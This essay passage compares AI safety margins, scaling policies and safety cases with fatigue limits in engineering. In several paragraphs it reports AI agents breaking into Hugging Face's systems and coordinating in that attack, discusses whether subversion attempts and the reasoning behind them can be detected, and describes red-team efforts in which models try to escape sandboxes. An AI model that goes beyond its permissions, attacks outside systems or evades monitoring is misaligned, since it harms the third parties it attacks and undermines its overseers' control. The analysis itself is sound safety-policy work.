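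Task length is a more promising load, at least for some failures. In Mittal's hidden-chain tests, the success rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell steeply between eight and sixteen links. If the negative logarithm of the success rate is proportional to a power of the length, the exponent is nearly 4, close to the value Paris first proposed for cracks. Splitting a sixteen-link chain into four fresh runs of four links would then raise the success rate from 13% to about 96%, provided each run received the correct starting point from the previous one. This estimate rests on a few trials of one model on an artificial task, and splitting the chain would not help if the chance of failure per step were constant.

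Permissions, meaning what a system can read, change or connect to, are the load that developers have reduced most visibly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing work in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restored a more limited way of running code. It also reduced standing privileges, the access rights that a program holds all the time. Permissions have no natural unit, however, so nobody can plot failures against them as Basquin plotted life against stress. A system with half as many permissions might be just as dangerous if it keeps the important one.

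OpenAI has since proposed limiting capability itself, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal defines the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, alongside other tests. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Perplexity is a number closely related to the loss in scaling fits. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' values are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Capability, the load in this analogy, could therefore rise while perplexity stayed the same. The published values also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

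### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) used a numerical margin on capability in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set the safety measures it would need before training or releasing more capable models. It measured the margin in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability without any improvement in training techniques. It converted ability to computing power using scaling trends, such as the fall in loss on a test set.

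Anthropic committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become a real concern. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, so that the tests trigger at 10. A model at just under 10 units passes, and training can continue to just under 40 before the next test. In the worst case, the margin is a factor of 1.5.

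Anthropic's only stated reason for the size of the buffer was that 6 is larger than 4, so training could continue safely during the tests. It cited no measurement of how quickly dangerous capabilities appear as compute grows, or of how far the tests might underestimate them. It also acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do. A scatter factor of 4, by contrast, is derived from a measured spread and a chosen chance of failure.

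OpenAI's first comparable policy set a smaller interval, requiring tests at least every twofold increase in effective training compute, according to the summary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. A critique, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, does cite some evidence on the size of the step. In research by Olsson and colleagues, in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold step covers 86% of that range and a twofold step 43%. One ability in one line of research is thin evidence for a general rule, but more evidence of this kind could justify a multiple.

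Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold interval but dropped the sixfold buffer, on the grounds that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict the right size. It also extended the interval from three months to six for improvements made after training, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to test thoroughly.

The longer interval matters if Anthropic's rough estimate is right that improvements after training are equivalent to a factor of 3 a year. Three months of improvements would then give a factor of 1.3, which multiplied by a fourfold increase in effective compute makes 5.3, just under the old sixfold buffer. Six months would give 1.7, which makes 6.9. By this estimate, a model could exceed the old buffer without triggering a full assessment, although the policy let the company's Responsible Scaling Officer order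 one earlier.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced the fourfold interval with a Risk Report every three to six months and an additional analysis whenever Anthropic releases a "significantly more capable" model. The new policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, because Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests or safeguards will be adequate. If the argument fails, Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when its competitors all have strong safeguards. A scatter factor on an aircraft part works partly because the operator must retire the part when it reaches the limit, whatever competing airlines do.

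*Responsible Scaling*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests a margin on probability. A company would set its threshold for one level of safeguards at an annual risk 100 times lower than the threshold for the next level. If the higher threshold were 1 in 10,000 a year, the lower would be 1 in a million. A factor of 100 is larger than the average error in the rare-failure forecasts, but those researchers could check their forecasts against 90,000 queries. Nobody has a comparable record for annual chances of catastrophe, so there is no measured error to compare with the factor of 100.

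### Safety cases instead of a number

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Each new model is therefore like a new alloy in fatigue testing.

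Most of the safeguards in the guidelines are procedures. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. These checks partly serve the same purpose as aviation inspections, since they look for problems in the system that is actually running. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model.

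OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach to later stages. Models train without live internet access, then go to employees and finally to the public, with a safety review before each step. This schedule raises the load gradually, but there is no curve to predict where failures begin.

A safety case can still contain numbers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi lists four claims that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will assess at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If Apollo checked 100,000 independent runs and found no attempt, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 100,000 for runs of that kind. This bound needs no fitted curve, but it assumes that Apollo would notice an attempt. That is why another of the claims, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable,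 is important.

### Limits without a theory

Early fatigue practice supports setting conservative limits before anyone understands the failure. The operators who replaced mail-coach axles after 60,000 km had no S-N curve, and Wöhler proposed his factor of two a century before Paris related crack growth to ΔK. They only needed to know that more distance or stress made failure more likely, and to choose a low enough limit. OpenAI acted on similar reasoning in August 2026 when, according to Help Net Security, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and did smaller-scale training first. A crude limit like this reduces performance or causes some delay, but the company can set it without waiting for a theory.

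The coach operators could find a good limit because they had seen enough axles break, and the next axle was much like the last. AI developers have less of both advantages. According to Asianet Newsable, Robinson argues that releasing systems and fixing the problems that appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that "the time for trial and error is over" because future failures may be too damaging to learn from. Models also change so quickly that a limit learned from one may be wrong for the next.

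A margin also protects only against the failure it was calculated for. Even if a developer had measured a model's rate of harmful answers perfectly and allowed for a rate 50 times higher, that margin would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated during a cybersecurity test. The inspection interval for Aloha's aircraft had the same weakness, because it was calculated for one crack and did not allow for cracks at many rivet holes.

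Restricting permissions also protects against failures that nobody has measured. An agent without internet access cannot attack another company's servers, whether or not anyone thought to test for that, much as extra metal helps against an unexpected load. But the restriction must hold, and OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of them. The Air Force's cold test of the F-111 was similar, but engineers could also use it to calculate when the next test was due. OpenAI cannot calculate this from a sandbox surviving an attack, so it has to keep repeating the test.
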